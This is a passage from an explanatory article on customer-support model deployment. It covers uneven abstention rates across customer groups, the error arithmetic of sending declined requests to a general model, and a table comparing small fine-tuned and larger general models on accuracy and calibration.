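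Refusals are also uneven. The filter answers every billing question but turns away 90% of customers who want a refund, and limits for each group can make this worse by lowering coverage further where the model is weak. Refusals may depend on how people write as well as what they want. Errors in punctuation and layout caused most of METEO's rejections, so a similar filter might decline careless typists more often than careful ones with the same problem. A company can detect this only if it measures coverage separately for each group.

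The declined requests could go to a general model instead of a person. If that model answers 90% of the 360 correctly, it adds 36 errors to the 18 that the filter already lets through, for a total error rate of 5.4% with every request answered. But the model's accuracy must be measured on requests that the filter declines, because these may be harder than average. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that small decision models and larger language models tend to fail on the same items. If the general model got only 80% of the declined requests right, the total error rate would be 9.0%.

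### Narrow models against general ones

If a general model can take over the declined requests, the company might ask why it needs the narrow model. Saeed and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison between a small fine-tuned model and a general one with almost seven times as many weights. The table gives accuracy in every row except the last, which gives calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy (lower is better).

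| Test | Fine-tuned 0.6B | General 4B | Fine-tuned 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four tasks used for fine-tuning | 78.5% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Bank messages, 77 intents | 19.2% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Financial news, 20 topics | 38.2% | 60.2% | 59.5% |
| General knowledge | 46.5% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| News topics in very unusual proportions | 89.0% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Average calibration error under shift | 0.087 | 0.182 | 0.078 |

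The general model was more accurate on nearly every task, including those the small model was trained on. Its lead was largest on the bank messages, a kind of task that wasn't in the fine-tuning data. The small model was slightly more accurate on one version of the news task. Its confidence also predicted its accuracy much better than the general model's did, which matters for deciding when to abstain.

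This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models also differ in size. The two 4B columns compare models of the same size, and there fine-tuning barely changed accuracy but, together with a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities, cut calibration error by more than half. A company that can afford to run the larger model may therefore gain most by fine-tuning it.

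A small fine-tuned model can still roughly match a larger general one on a task that its training covers. Saeed and colleagues quote earlier results by Li and Wagle in which the same 0.6B model scored between 54.9% and 60.5% on the bank messages after fine-tuning on data that included customer intents. That is about level with the general 4B model, although the samples and methods differed. The robot pilot's results were also mixed. The general agent followed an unfamiliar instruction that both fine-tuned policies failed to follow, but it did worse than one of them across the standard tasks.

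All the language models in this comparison are small by 2026 standards. A leading general model would probably answer many more refund requests correctly, but the company would still need labelled refund cases to find out how many and to set a threshold. If the company rents the model from a provider that doesn't expose its internal representations, it also can't use a correctness probe to decide when to abstain.
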